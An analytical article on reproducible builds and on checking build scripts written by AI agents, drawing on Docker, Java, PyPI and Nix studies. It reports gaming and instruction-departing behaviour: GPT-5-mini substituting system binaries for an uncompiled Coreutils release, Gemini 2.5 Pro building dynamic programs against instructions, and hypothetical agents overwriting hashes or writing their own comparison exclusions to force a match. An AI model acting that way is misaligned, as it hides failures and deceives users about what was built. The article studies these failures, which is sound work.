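Indirect dependencies, the packages that a project's own packages require, make builds more likely to differ. Their versions can change even when a developer pins every package in the project's own list. The typical agent-written Python project that Vangala and colleagues describe declared 3 packages and loaded 37. If the other 34 all followed the 30-day model, two builds one day apart would differ with a probability of 68%, even with the 3 declared packages pinned.

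### What two years did to real Dockerfiles

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, measured the effect of time by repeating 5,298 container builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, with the same source and Dockerfile, only 3,836 (72%) still built. Missing base images explained just 43 of the failures.

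For 1,096 of the rebuilt images, they could also compare the installed packages with those in the original image. Only 70 images had the same version of every package. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. File contents matched completely in 4 images.

The 30-day model predicts even more change. Under that model, almost every unpinned package should have had a new release after nearly two years, but in a typical image most packages kept their versions. Some of these were presumably pinned, and a Linux distribution updates many of its packages only rarely within one release. The model is still right that one change is enough to produce a mismatch in an image with many packages.

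Builds can also fail intermittently. *Dockerfile Flakiness* (2024) followed the Dockerfiles of 8,132 open-source projects for nine months and found that 798, or 9.8%, failed at some point or behaved unpredictably even though nobody had edited the file. Some failed permanently after a dependency disappeared, while others failed only occasionally.

Malka and colleagues checked the Dockerfiles in their study against common recommendations, many of which concern pinning, and found that compliance was only weakly related to how well the images rebuilt. It explained 5% of the variation in whether an image still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact versions. A few pinning rules were associated with slightly worse results. The researchers make no causal claims, and they suspect that other influences, such as changes in the base image, obscure the pattern.

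The pinning measure probably explains part of the weakness. The tool checked for a version number next to each package that the Dockerfile installs by name. It could not detect whether indirect dependencies were pinned, and those can change the image just as easily.

### Mismatches that have ordinary causes

The table for `tally` assumed that two immediate builds in the same container match. In practice they often don't, for reasons unrelated to paths, URLs or versions. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built 1,123 Dockerfiles from GitHub twice on the same host. Only 30 (2.7%) produced identical images. Giving Docker a fixed date and making it rewrite the timestamps made another 209 (18.6%) match. The other 884 still differed.

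Solarin then examined 954 comparisons to see what had changed. Timestamps and other file metadata still differed in all of them, system logs in 43% and caches or small databases in 37%. For example, a log that records when `apt-get` installed a package is different every time. Solarin also names floating versions among the main causes, but two builds on the same host measure their effect poorly if they run close together, because both get the same versions.

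Solarin's model Dockerfile fixes the base image by hash, sets the date and installs version 3.0.0 of Flask, a Python web framework. Two builds gave the same hash. But the Dockerfile doesn't pin the versions of the packages Flask requires, such as Werkzeug and Jinja2, so the same file could produce a different image a few weeks later.

Java has its own collection of harmless differences. For *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) rebuilt packages from Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, and compared them with the published reference artefacts. They kept 7,961 modules that had failed to match. Within these modules, 12,283 of the 34,271 artefacts differed. (Since the researchers selected for mismatches, this 36% isn't a failure rate for Java as a whole.) They sorted the causes into six groups:

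| Where the artefacts differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamps | a build date in the documentation or a properties file |
| Build manifest | the user name of whoever ran the build |
| File system | file permissions, or the order of files in the archive |
| Compiled code | two versions of the Java compiler translate the same line differently |
| Version-control details | the number of tags in the project's repository |
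| List of components | a random serial number |

Timestamps were the most common cause, and the researchers found them in ten kinds of places. In their earlier study of Nix packages, Malka and colleagues attributed about 15% of the mismatches to embedded build dates.

Many of these differences are false alarms for someone checking an agent's script, because standard build tools write such details into the artefact regardless of who wrote the script. Others reflect real faults. In Sharma and colleagues' data, one Apache project accepted any version of a build plugin from 1.2.5 upwards (`[1.2.5,)` in Maven's notation). The rebuild used a different version, and the plugin's output changed. Other artefacts contained absolute paths from the machine that built them. Comparing hashes cannot distinguish these faults from the harmless differences.

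Diffoscope, the Reproducible Builds project's comparison tool, unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ. Someone must then read its report. In the Java study, the median report was 102 KB and the largest was 3.4 GB.

Researchers have tried to reduce that work by removing harmless differences before the comparison. OSS-Rebuild, Google's tool for this, made 9.5% of the 12,283 pairs match. Sharma and colleagues extended it to handle more kinds of Java metadata and added a second tool that normalises compiled code, which together raised the share to 26.9%.

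Sharma and colleagues warn that careless normalisation can erase differences that matter. The risk is greater when the goal is to check the build script. A rebuilder looking for tampering can ignore a build directory recorded in the artefact, but that directory may be the only sign that the script depends on where it runs.

An easier way to separate noise from faults is to use the immediate rebuild as a control. If two builds in the same container differ, the cause must be something like the clock or a random number. If they match but a build on another machine differs, the cause is the machine or the directory. This works best when the tester changes one condition at a time.

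### Remedies and their limits

Each of the three faults has a standard remedy, and each remedy also changes what a rebuild can reveal.

*Path remapping* replaces the directory paths that a compiler records in the artefact with a fixed label, so the artefact no longer depends on the directory's name. Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment* describes a mismatch that arose because one build used a relative path and the other an absolute one. Compilers such as GCC support remapping, and Debian's developers extended their packaging tools to pass the mapping along. Remapping doesn't help when a script reads `/opt/shared/config.h`, because the compiler still needs the file. Copying the file into the project solves this by making it part of the source.

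A path can also be hardcoded as text inside the program, and a rebuild can't show that it is wrong because every build contains the same text. Monis and colleagues give the example of a program that calls `/usr/bin/git`. On Nix, which keeps programs elsewhere, it builds successfully but fails when someone runs it.

*Lock files* also cover indirect dependencies, which makes them much stronger than exact versions in the project's own list. He and colleagues point out two limits in npm. A lock file works only for the application at the top of the dependency tree, since a library cannot pass its locked versions on to the projects that use it. And when someone regenerates the file, npm picks the newest versions that the ranges allow. An agent that deletes and recreates a lock file to get past an error can therefore change dozens of dependencies at once, and the rebuild will still match because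 the new versions are now declared inputs.

Lock files do not control everything that affects a build. Monis and colleagues note that Rust's lock file does not cover the actions of `build.rs`, a small program that runs during a project's build and can look for libraries on the machine. Fixed versions also stay in place until somebody updates them, even after a security flaw becomes public.

*Archived package snapshots* keep old versions available. According to Levsen's 2015 talk, snapshot.debian.org stores every state of Debian's package archive, which at the time took up 29 terabytes in 17 million files. A program called srebuild, then a prototype, looked up the versions in a package's `.buildinfo` file, found the right snapshot, installed those versions and started the build.

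The `.buildinfo` file for `tally` records which version of zlib the original build used, and the rebuilder installs the same version from the snapshot. The rebuild therefore matches even years later, although the script still doesn't specify a version. In the formula, the rebuilder has moved zlib from u to d without changing b. A check for tampering requires this, but it also means that a long record of matches in Debian is no evidence that a script pins its dependencies.

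Debian's archive holds only Debian packages, so the word list from `example.org` could still vanish. Malka and colleagues' Nix experiment shows how much rebuilding depends on what an archive stores. More than 99% of the old packages still built, compared with 72% of the Dockerfiles, but the researchers took the source code and the build environment from Nix's own storage, so a file that had disappeared from its original website could not cause a failure. The comparison therefore partly reflects whether somebody had saved the inputs.

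*Hashes on downloads* protect against a file that changes at the same address. For the word list, the agent could add one line after the `curl` command:

```
	echo "<hash>  stopwords.h" | sha256sum -c
```

If the website later returns a file that doesn't match the hash, the command reports an error and the build stops. This failure is easier to interpret than a mismatch between builds because the error message names the file. The hash can't be used to recover the old list, so somebody has to keep a copy.

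### Where the hash comes from

A hash can only show that a file matches the one it was calculated from. Vibenix, the agent that Monis and colleagues built to write package definitions for Nix, needs a hash for every file that the build downloads. When it doesn't have one, it enters a dummy value. Nix downloads the file, finds that the hashes don't match and gives the downloaded file's actual hash in its error message. The agent then copies that hash into the package definition and builds again.

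This practice is called *trust on first use*. The user accepts whatever arrives the first time and requires the same thing from then on. Monis and colleagues say it matches best practice among people who write Nix packages by hand, so the agent is no more careless than they are.

The hash shows whether the file has changed since the agent first downloaded it, but not whether the file is safe. If an attacker replaces the file after that download, the build stops and the attack fails. If the attacker replaced it beforehand, the agent has recorded the hash of the malicious file. Every rebuilder then downloads that file, confirms its hash and produces an identical artefact. If the website's owner later restores the genuine file, builds will start to fail because its hash doesn't match the recorded one.

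A second source for the hash reduces the risk. Some projects publish hashes or signatures on a separate server, so an attacker would have to tamper with both servers. Downloading the file again from another network can help detect tampering in transit, but not a bad file that the original server sends to everyone.

Agents may add a risk here because they try to fix errors. A hash error is routine when a package is new or has just moved to a new version. Otherwise, it means that a file changed without explanation, and somebody should find out why. An agent that copies in the new hash in both cases would hide the change that the hash was there to detect. Monis and colleagues do not report such a case, but the mistaken repair follows the same steps as the dummy-value method.

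### Which of the 364 smells a rebuild could reveal

Ghammam and Almukhtar used a scanner to find 364 build smells in agents' pull requests. They did not sort the smells by the detection rule, so the classification below is based only on the smells' definitions. It depends on whether each type of smell involves an input that could differ between two builds.

| Smell | New cases | Input that could vary | Rebuild that could reveal it |
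|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard usage | 97 | the version chosen, or the order of matching files | later, or with the files in another order |
| Hardcoded paths or URLs | 25 | the file at that place or address | on another machine, later or offline |
| Missing version | 19 | the version chosen | later |
| Insecure URLs | 2 | the downloaded file | later or offline |
| Inconsistent dependency management | 1 | the version chosen | later |
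| All other types | 220 | none | none |

At most 144 of the smells, or 40%, could therefore cause a mismatch or a failed rebuild. The remaining 220, such as outdated dependencies and hardcoded passwords, are the same for every rebuilder.

Deprecated dependencies and missing error handling can still contribute indirectly to a different result. A deprecated package may disappear from its package repository, although a well-maintained one can too. A script without error handling may continue after a failed download and produce an incomplete artefact. In that case the download is the input that varies, and the missing error handling only causes a mismatch where the build would otherwise have failed.

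The figure of 144 is an upper bound, and the true number is probably much lower. Many of the 97 wildcards may select source files rather than versions, which causes no trouble if the build tool sorts the files. A Maven dependency without a version often gets an exact one from another project file, and a lock file may fix versions that the build script leaves open.

Some of the paths and URLs have no effect on the artefact. One Gradle script that Ghammam and Almukhtar quote contained hardcoded addresses for uploading the finished package. Changing these would send the artefact somewhere else without changing any of its bits.

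## Which guarantees still hold when a model wrote the script?

A rebuild would miss most of the smells that agents add to build scripts, which seriously limits its use as a check on the script. This doesn't weaken the defence against tampering for which Bitcoin's and Debian's developers adopted reproducible builds, because that defence never depended on the script's quality. When independent rebuilders run an agent's script and get the published file, users have the same guarantees as they would with one written by hand.

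One guarantee is that the published program was built from this source code, this build script and these declared dependencies. This guarantee holds no matter who wrote the script, even if the script is bad. The script is therefore worth reviewing, because any mistake found there also went into the published program.

A match also shows that no single build machine altered the file. To still get a match, an intruder would have to make the same change on the rebuilders' machines, which is equally hard whether a person or a model wrote the script.

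Finally, anyone who distrusts the existing rebuilders can repeat the build and compare the hashes without the publisher's help. Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that the list of software used in a build, which is recorded so that others can repeat it, also helps people find out whether the build included a tool known to be compromised, even if nobody gets the bits to match.

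The first two guarantees apply only after a match, and an agent that leaves dependencies unpinned can make matches rarer.

### Why more rebuilders do not improve the script

Suppose an attacker has replaced a published file, and each of three independent rebuilders has a 1% chance of being under that attacker's control. If users accept a file only when all three confirm it, the false file gets through with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Under the majority rule that Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest, two compromised rebuilders are enough, so the probability rises to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about one in 3,400.

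Now suppose that 10% of agents' scripts build the wrong program, and do so in the same way on every machine. An honest rebuilder who runs one of these scripts will always get the wrong program, so the probability that all three rebuilders confirm a wrong program is still 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 10%.

| Independent rebuilders | Chance that all are compromised | Chance that the script is wrong |
|---|---|---|
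| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

The values in the middle column shrink because the rebuilders fail independently. If they share a component that can fail, such as a compiler with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, the risk stays near 1 in 1,000 no matter how many rebuilders join. The build script is the extreme case of a shared component, because the procedure requires every rebuilder to use the same one.

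The 10% and the condition that the fault looks the same everywhere are both assumptions. Some wrong scripts do cause mismatches. If 40% of them did and every correct script matched, 96% of all scripts would match, made up of the 90% that are correct and 6% that are wrong. The chance that a matching script is wrong would then be 0.06/0.96, or about 6%. Further rebuilds under the same conditions would not lower it.

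### When the comparison does test the script

If somebody trustworthy has already published the finished program, a tester can compare that file, the *reference artefact*, with the output of a new script the agent writes for the same source. The maintainers' script produced the reference, so a fault in the agent's script can show up as a difference between the two files.

The strongest case for using reproducible builds with AI agents is that the tester doesn't have to trust the script's author. Working out how a stranger built a package may take dozens of attempts, but checking each attempt takes one build and one comparison with that package. A bad attempt wastes some machine time. Beyond the comparison, the tester only has to make sure that the script builds the program from source instead of downloading the finished copy.

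As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed scripts would build a different program from the published one. Suppose also that wrong scripts match the reference 1% of the time, because the comparison ignores the part that differs, and that right scripts match only 60% of the time, because timestamps and tool versions prevent the rest from matching. Then 540 right scripts and 1 wrong script match, so a match lowers the chance that a script is wrong from 10% to 1 in 541, or about 0.2%.

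A mismatch is much weaker evidence. In the same example, 360 right scripts and 99 wrong ones fail to match, so only 22% of the scripts that fail are wrong.

### How OSS Rebuild works

Public package registries hold plenty of reference artefacts, but the scripts that built them are often hard to recover. PyPI and npm, unlike Debian, let maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the result. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that the registry therefore has no authoritative record of the build.

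Even the original CI workflow is a poor substitute for such a record. Solarin and colleagues used their own machine to re-run the release workflows of 210 packages from npm and Crates.io, the main Rust package registry. This improved the outcome for only five. About nine in ten packages that were otherwise easy to reproduce failed to build this way.

Google's OSS Rebuild instead works out a new script for each package. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, July 2025) announced the project for packages on PyPI, npm and Crates.io. OSS Rebuild follows a four-step procedure.

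The software searches the published package and its metadata for clues to the source repository, the exact *commit* (a saved state of the source code), the build tool and the commands. From these it infers a build definition, which serves as the build script. If this fails, people can write a definition by hand.

**Rebuilding the package.** OSS Rebuild runs the definition in a container on its own infrastructure. The code also includes timewarp, a proxy that filters a package registry's responses by date. This presumably lets a build get the dependency versions that were available when the maintainer published the package, even if the project never pinned them.

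The software normalises the published and rebuilt packages, for example by removing an archive's compression, and then checks whether they are the same.

**Signing an attestation.** If the rebuild matches the published package, OSS Rebuild publishes a *provenance attestation*, a signed statement of which source, script and machine produced an artefact. According to OSS Rebuild, the attestation includes the Dockerfile used for the rebuild, so anyone can repeat it with one command. If the published package contains code that is missing from the public repository, the project issues no attestation.

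OSS Rebuild doesn't need the maintainer to take part. Suozzo, in *Trust Nothing, Trace Everything*, a talk from early 2026, gives the example of a maintainer who publishes from a laptop and still gets an attestation from a trusted builder. The main limit is coverage, since the project rebuilds only the most popular packages. A small obstacle is that, according to the documentation OSS Rebuild (2026) published in April, users must either log in to Google Cloud to check the signatures or turn the check off.

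How often the procedure succeeds depends heavily on the build definitions. Solarin and colleagues ran OSS Rebuild and their own pipeline, AVP, on 600 popular packages. AVP confirmed 331 of them (55%) and OSS Rebuild confirmed 158 (26%). AVP confirmed 74% of the Rust packages that OSS Rebuild did not already cover, while OSS Rebuild confirmed none of them. But OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it covered, confirming 46% to AVP's 39%, because people maintain its definitions for packages that need unusual build steps, whereas AVP uses the same standard commands for every package.

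Build definitions written by people also go out of date. *AROMA+* (2026) compares a tool that extracts build information for Java packages with Reproducible Central, a project whose contributors write build definitions by hand. For the older versions of one package, the handwritten definitions still used a broken link to the source, while the tool found the working one.

### Language models as authors of build definitions

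A language model might help most with unusual packages. In the 2025 announcement, Suozzo notes that projects often describe their build and release process in ordinary prose, which language models can use but fixed rules handle badly. Suozzo reports that Google's first experiments showed the approach was viable with limited human help, "even in the most complex builds", but gives no success rate.

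The project's code now contains such an agent. pkg.go.dev's *agent* (2026) documents a component that proposes a build strategy for a package and records each attempt, up to a set maximum. The documentation describes the interface and contains no results either.

Solarin and colleagues provide some evidence from 2026, although they used an agent to diagnose failed matches, not to write whole scripts. Two researchers first studied 48 packages by hand, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. A coding agent then analysed 134 more. For each package, it guessed why the rebuild differed, edited a Dockerfile to fix that cause and rebuilt the package. The researchers accepted the explanation only if the new artefact was closer to the published one, and a second agent reviewed the classification.

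The agent's explanation therefore had to pass an experimental test. This process identified 185 causes, most commonly different versions of build tools or dependencies (47) and changes that a CI workflow had made to the source (38). The researchers warn that a successful correction may reveal a contributing cause and miss the main one. They counted causes, so their results don't show how often an agent can produce a complete matching script.

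An agent that may try many times needs a stricter comparison than one that gets a single attempt, because each wrong script is another chance for a false match. If a wrong script has a 1% chance of passing a loose comparison, 50 independent wrong attempts have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of producing at least one false match. With a bit-for-bit comparison, the chance of an accidental match is negligible.

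### Two tools and 10,449 Python releases

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) report the largest recent test of inferred build definitions on Python packages. They took up to five recent releases of each of 2,500 highly ranked PyPI packages. After removing duplicates and any releases that contained compiled machine code, they had 10,449 releases. They tried to rebuild each one with OSS Rebuild and with macaron, a similar tool from Oracle. The rebuilds took about 24 days on one computer.

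Both tools use programmed rules to infer their definitions. For Java projects, *Unlocking Reproducibility* (2025) describes how macaron traces the steps of a CI workflow to find likely build commands and gives each a confidence score. The study shows how well the comparison works when a machine has proposed the script, but it doesn't measure language models.

The artefacts were *wheels*, the archives in which most Python packages reach their users.

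| Result | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0% of releases) | 5,908 (56.5% of releases) |
| Bit-for-bit identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Same source code as the published wheel | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilds) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilds) |
| Equivalent after normalisation | 3,588 (60.2% of same-source rebuilds) | 4,374 (78.9% of same-source rebuilds) |

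The percentages have different denominators. Of all 10,449 releases, macaron produced an equivalent wheel for 34% and OSS Rebuild for 42%, so each tool left most releases unconfirmed.

Many failures had little to do with the packages' build scripts. Macaron could not identify or reach the source repository or commit in 42% of its failures. OSS Rebuild failed on 343 releases because it expected a slightly different spelling of a folder name, such as `Pygments` where the wheel had `pygments`.

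Dietrich and White checked the source separately because comparing artefacts means little if the builds started from different code. They matched the Python files in each published wheel with those in the repository, removed comments and formatting, and compared the hashes. They counted the source as the same if the hashes matched within every pair and every Python file in the wheel had a counterpart in the repository.

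So few wheels are identical that a strict policy would be almost useless here. A security team that investigated every mismatch would have to look at more than 80% of the rebuilds. Dietrich and White expect that engineers faced with so many false alarms would start to ignore them and miss the real attacks.

### What normalised equivalence gives up

Normalised equivalence, which ignores differences judged harmless, depends on a normalising function, here called norm. Two packages are equivalent if

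norm(p₁) = norm(p₂)

Identical packages always pass this test, but different ones may pass too. The hard part is choosing a function that removes only what doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

The wheel for version 2.2.1 of the package absl-py shows why such a function is useful. It contains a line naming the tool that made it, setuptools 75.6.0. Rebuilding the wheel with a newer setuptools leaves the program itself the same but changes the version number in that line. This also changes a second file, which lists the hash of nearly every file in the wheel, and so changes the hash of the whole archive.

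Dietrich and White wrote a tool called daleq4py to recognise such cases. It turns each wheel into a table of facts, such as the name of the build tool and the hash of each file. It then removes some facts and rewrites others, using rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language. If the two final tables are equal, the wheels are equivalent. The tool also records which rules it applied to which facts, so an engineer can see why it accepted a difference.

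daleq4py's rules ignore differences in comments and formatting in Python code, line endings in text files, the location of licence files and the version of a known build tool. They also treat different spellings of the same dependency requirement as equal. An attacker might try to exploit these rules by putting fake facts into a wheel's metadata, so daleq4py renames entries that imitate its own labels and issues a warning.

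Normalisation requires more trust than comparing hashes, which any user can do without judging the software. With normalised equivalence, the rebuilt file and the downloaded file have different hashes, so the user must rely on the rebuilder's rules or run the same comparison. Dietrich and White designed their rules to preserve behaviour, but the rules have been checked only by people reading them, not by computer. Even a reasonable rule such as ignoring comments has odd exceptions. A Python program can read its own source file, so a changed comment could in principle change what the program does.

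The rules can also remove evidence about the build script. According to pkg.go.dev's *stabilize* (2026), before OSS Rebuild compares archives in common formats, it discards their file order, timestamps, owners, permissions and compression. For Java archives, it also discards more than sixty metadata entries, such as the Java version and the source commit. If an agent's script doesn't mark a program file as executable, the archives can still match, because OSS Rebuild gives every file the same permissions before comparing them.

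OSS Rebuild also allows custom rules, which can replace text in chosen files or exclude whole files from the comparison. Each rule has a field for explaining why it is needed. These rules help with awkward packages, but an agent that can write both the build script and the exclusions could get a match by excluding whatever differs, so somebody else should decide on the exclusions.

Solarin and colleagues make the loss easier to see by reporting how close each match is.

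| Level | What must be the same | Differences ignored |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | every bit | none |
| L2 | the files and their contents | archive details such as timestamps, order and permissions |
| L3 | the code | documentation, generated metadata and some lock files |
| L4 | the behaviour | anything that analysis shows has no effect when the program runs |

They did not attempt L4, because the analysis it needs may be incomplete or wrong. They treat an L3 match as evidence that a package came from its source, but not as proof that every ignored difference is safe.

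L3 is a poor level for checking whether an agent pinned its dependencies. If a rebuild picks newer versions, the only sign may be a changed lock file, which L3 can ignore. If a newer version changes the code, the difference is still visible at L3. For example, the maintainers of the Python package tidesurf built version 0.2.1 with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C. The rebuild used Cython 3.2.6 and generated different C files.

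### A successful build of the wrong version

One release in Dietrich and White's study shows why a successful build is not enough. Freezegun is a Python library that lets programmers fake the current date in tests. OSS Rebuild and Macaron both tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 and found the right repository. OSS Rebuild chose the commit the maintainers had labelled 1.5.2, but Macaron chose an earlier one. Macaron's build finished without an error but produced version 1.5.1.

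Macaron had taken the commit from the package's own provenance attestation, which named the commit that had started the release workflow. A later commit changed the version number from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and the maintainers published the package from that later commit. The attestation was accurate about what had started the workflow, but Macaron used it as a record of the source that went into the package. Macaron's developers have since fixed the problem.

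This result would have passed a test that checks only whether the project builds. Two independent rebuilders using macaron's definition would probably also have agreed, since both would have built the same wrong commit. But comparing the result with a reference artefact, in this case the published wheel, reveals the mistake because the version numbers differ.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of normalisation. At L3, Solarin and colleagues ignore differences in Python metadata and generated version files, among others. If a project keeps its version number only in such files, a wheel with the wrong number might still pass.

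Solarin and colleagues attributed 11 of their 185 causes to the same mistake, a rebuild from the wrong commit, often because a release workflow had changed the source after it started. They also compared using the commit recorded in an attestation with guessing it from other clues, for the same set of packages. Using the recorded commit raised the share of confirmed packages by at most 3.6 percentage points, and in RubyGems, the store for Ruby packages, it lowered the share by 0.9 points.

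### Software without a trustworthy reference

The method needs a published artefact, and new software doesn't have one. When an agent writes a project from scratch, its own build produces the first artefact, so comparing another build with that file tests only whether the build is repeatable. Established packages can have the same problem. Macaron built 470 releases that had no comparable wheel on PyPI, so Dietrich and White had nothing to check the results against.

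Moving software to a different type of processor also removes the reference, because the new machine code is supposed to differ from the old. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tests whether language models can repair packages that fail to build after such a move, and counts a repair as successful if the package builds. That may be the best available test for a large collection of packages, but the wrong version of freezegun would also have passed it.

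An older release can sometimes serve as a partial reference. If an agent rewrites a build script and the program is supposed to stay the same, a tester can build the last release with the new script and compare the result with the published file. This works less well if the agent has also added a dependency or a source file, since the old release lacks them.

A match also covers only the finished file. A script could produce the right program while sending passwords from the build machine to a stranger. Suozzo describes an ordinary rebuild as a black box that either matches or doesn't, and OSS Rebuild now also monitors what happens during builds.

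The reference may be faulty. If an attacker altered the published file on the maintainers' build machine, a rebuild from clean source will differ from it, and the method works as intended. But if the fault was already in the source or in the maintainers' script, an agent can match the reference only by reproducing the fault. For example, if the reference includes an old library with a known security flaw, a script that uses a safer version will fail the comparison.

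The backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, is one such case. An attacker spent years gaining the project's trust and became a maintainer. As Suozzo recounts, the attacker hid parts of the backdoor in the public source code and put the trigger only in the source archive that distributions such as Debian used for their builds. Debian's package contained the backdoor and still rebuilt identically. If an agent had built xz from the public repository alone, its artefact would have lacked the trigger and differed from Debian's. The agent could have fixed the mismatch by switching to the source archive, but the backdoored program would then have passed the comparison.

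## Can a build match on every rebuild and still be wrong?

A build can match on every rebuild and still be wrong. Debian's backdoored xz package, for example, rebuilt identically. A match is evidence that the build is repeatable, but not that the artefact works or that the script does what somebody asked for.

The formula B(s, b, d, u) can express only the claim about repetition, which is that the artefact stays the same when the undeclared inputs u change. Somebody has to run or inspect the artefact to learn whether it works. Checking whether the script does what the user wanted also requires the user's request, which isn't an input to the build.

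Suppose a user asks an agent to compile `tally`, the word-counting program, from `tally.c` and zlib. The table compares four scripts the agent might write. All the rebuilds run in the same container.

| What the script does | Does the build repeat? | Does the program work? | Is it what the user asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles `tally.c` with zlib | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same, but puts the current time in the version message | No | Yes | Yes |
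| Copies the system's `wc` program and names it `tally` | Yes | On plain text only | No |
| Creates an empty file named `tally` | Yes | No | No |

`wc` is the word counter that comes with Unix-like systems. Unlike `tally`, it can't read compressed files, but a tester who tried only plain text would not notice. The rebuild check rejects only the script that embeds the time, even though the program that script builds is fine. It accepts the empty file because every rebuild produces an identical one.

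### Nix packages that built but did not work

The best figures on how often a successful build produces a broken program come from Vibenix, an agent that Monis and colleagues built to write package definitions for Nix. Given only a project's web address, Vibenix fetches the source, and a language model reads the README and file list, summarises what the project needs and picks a template for its programming language. Nix then tries to build the package in its sandbox. If the build fails, the model reads the error log, searches for missing packages and edits the definition, and Nix tries again. The loop ends at the first successful build or when the attempts run out.

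The test set, NixBench, contains 472 packages that people added to Nix's public collection between August and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Monis and colleagues left out packages that needed changes to the source code or took more than 15 minutes to build, so the set is probably easier than the collection as a whole. Vibenix could not fetch or unpack the source for six packages.

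On the other 466, Vibenix produced a buildable package in 95.3% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, at a cost of 14 cents each. With GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper model whose weights OpenAI has published, the rate was 89.3%. Most of this success comes from the loop, since nix-ai-help, which requests a definition from the model only once, produced a buildable package in 5.6% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5.

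Monis and colleagues then checked 100 packages by hand. They put each one in a virtual machine beside a human maintainer's version, compared the files and, where it made sense, ran the program. Only 47% of Claude Haiku 4.5's packages and 51% of GPT-OSS-120B's worked. The sampling error is about ten percentage points either way, so the difference between the models could be chance, but roughly half of the packages that built were broken.

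One of the faults was packaging a Python library as an application. Nix has one function for Python programs that people run and another for libraries that other programs import, and a definition that calls the wrong one can still build. A definition can also build with a dependency missing. In Vibenix's definition for the library stackstac, a comment marks the package pandas as added on an evaluator's feedback. This evaluator works only on packages that already build, so an earlier version must have built without pandas in its list of dependencies.

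The evaluator is part of an optional refinement step. A language model writes small scripts that run the finished package in a virtual machine, then suggests improvements. A second prompt tells the model to make those changes, and Vibenix keeps them only if the package still builds. After three rounds, 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's packages and 76% of GPT-OSS-120B's worked. The average cost with Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 15 to 33 cents.

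Automated tests missed this improvement entirely. Monis and colleagues had taken the checks that human maintainers wrote for their own versions of the packages and applied them to Vibenix's versions. Such checks existed for 200 of the 267 tasks in this part of the study. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were:

| Measure | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| The package builds | 94.0% | 92.9% |
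| It passes the maintainers' checks | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| It works when a person examines it | 47% | 82% |

Monis and colleagues suspect that some of the checks never ran. If a definition calls the function for applications, Nix may ignore a check meant for libraries, so the package passes untested. In that case, the 86% was too high from the start, and refinement fixed faults that the checks could not detect.

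They also tested Vibenix on repairing and updating existing definitions. Both models succeeded in 87.6% of 267 tasks, where success again meant that the package built. The paper reports no manual check of the repairs.

None of these figures measures reproducibility. Monis and colleagues describe hermetic builds as bit-for-bit reproducible, but they don't report building any package twice and comparing the results. The sandbox alone doesn't guarantee a match, but Malka and colleagues studied Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 and found that 91% matched in the best snapshot. If Vibenix's packages matched at that rate, and broken packages matched as often as working ones, about 48 of the 53 broken packages in every 100 would pass a rebuild.

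Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's cheaper models when it came out in October 2025, and the much stronger models available now would probably leave fewer packages broken. But a check that silently fails to run would still let a bad package through, whichever model wrote the build script.

### Working programs that nobody asked for

A program can also work and still not be the one the user wanted. *CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) tested 19 language models on 15 tasks that involved compiling real open-source programs. Each model got the unmodified source code, a Linux terminal and a goal. When the goal was to compile the download tool curl with standard settings, 96% of first attempts succeeded. Only 2% succeeded when the goal was a version of curl for ARM64 processors with all its libraries built in.

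One of the hardest tasks was to compile a 2003 release of GNU Coreutils, a collection of everyday commands such as `ls`, `cp` and `mv`. GPT-5-mini could not get the code to compile. Instead, it linked each command to the version already on the system or to BusyBox, a single program that imitates many such commands. In its reasoning, it called this "a practical fallback" that would make the utilities available in the folder the user had named.

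CompileBench's checks caught the substitution, and the attempt counted as a failure. Grabowski doesn't say which check caught it. For curl, the checks test whether the program reports the version that matches its source code. A similar check would have been enough here, because the system's utilities were far newer than 2003, but a test of whether `ls` lists files would have missed the substitution.

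A rebuild might well have passed too. Reduced to one command, the shortcut is a script that contains

```
ln -s /bin/ls result/ls
```

A symbolic link to `/bin/ls` stores only that path. Two machines with different versions of `ls` therefore produce the same link, and a comparison shows a difference only if it follows the link to the file. If the script copied the file instead, machines with different versions would produce different artefacts, but rebuilds in one standard container would still match.

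Hermetic builds offer limited protection here. Almost every build script uses commands such as `cp` and `mkdir`, so a sandbox normally includes Coreutils as a declared input. An agent that copied `ls` from there would be using only declared inputs. The artefact would then be the same on every rebuild, in any year, even though the compiler never read the 2003 source.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from its instructions more openly. Some tasks required a static program, which contains the code of all its libraries. Gemini sometimes produced a dynamic one, which needs those libraries on the user's machine. Its stated reason was that static programs were unnecessarily large. That view is defensible, and the dynamic program runs wherever the libraries are present. But it would not start for users who wanted a static program because their machines lack the libraries, no matter how many rebuilders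 had confirmed the build.

### The xz backdoor

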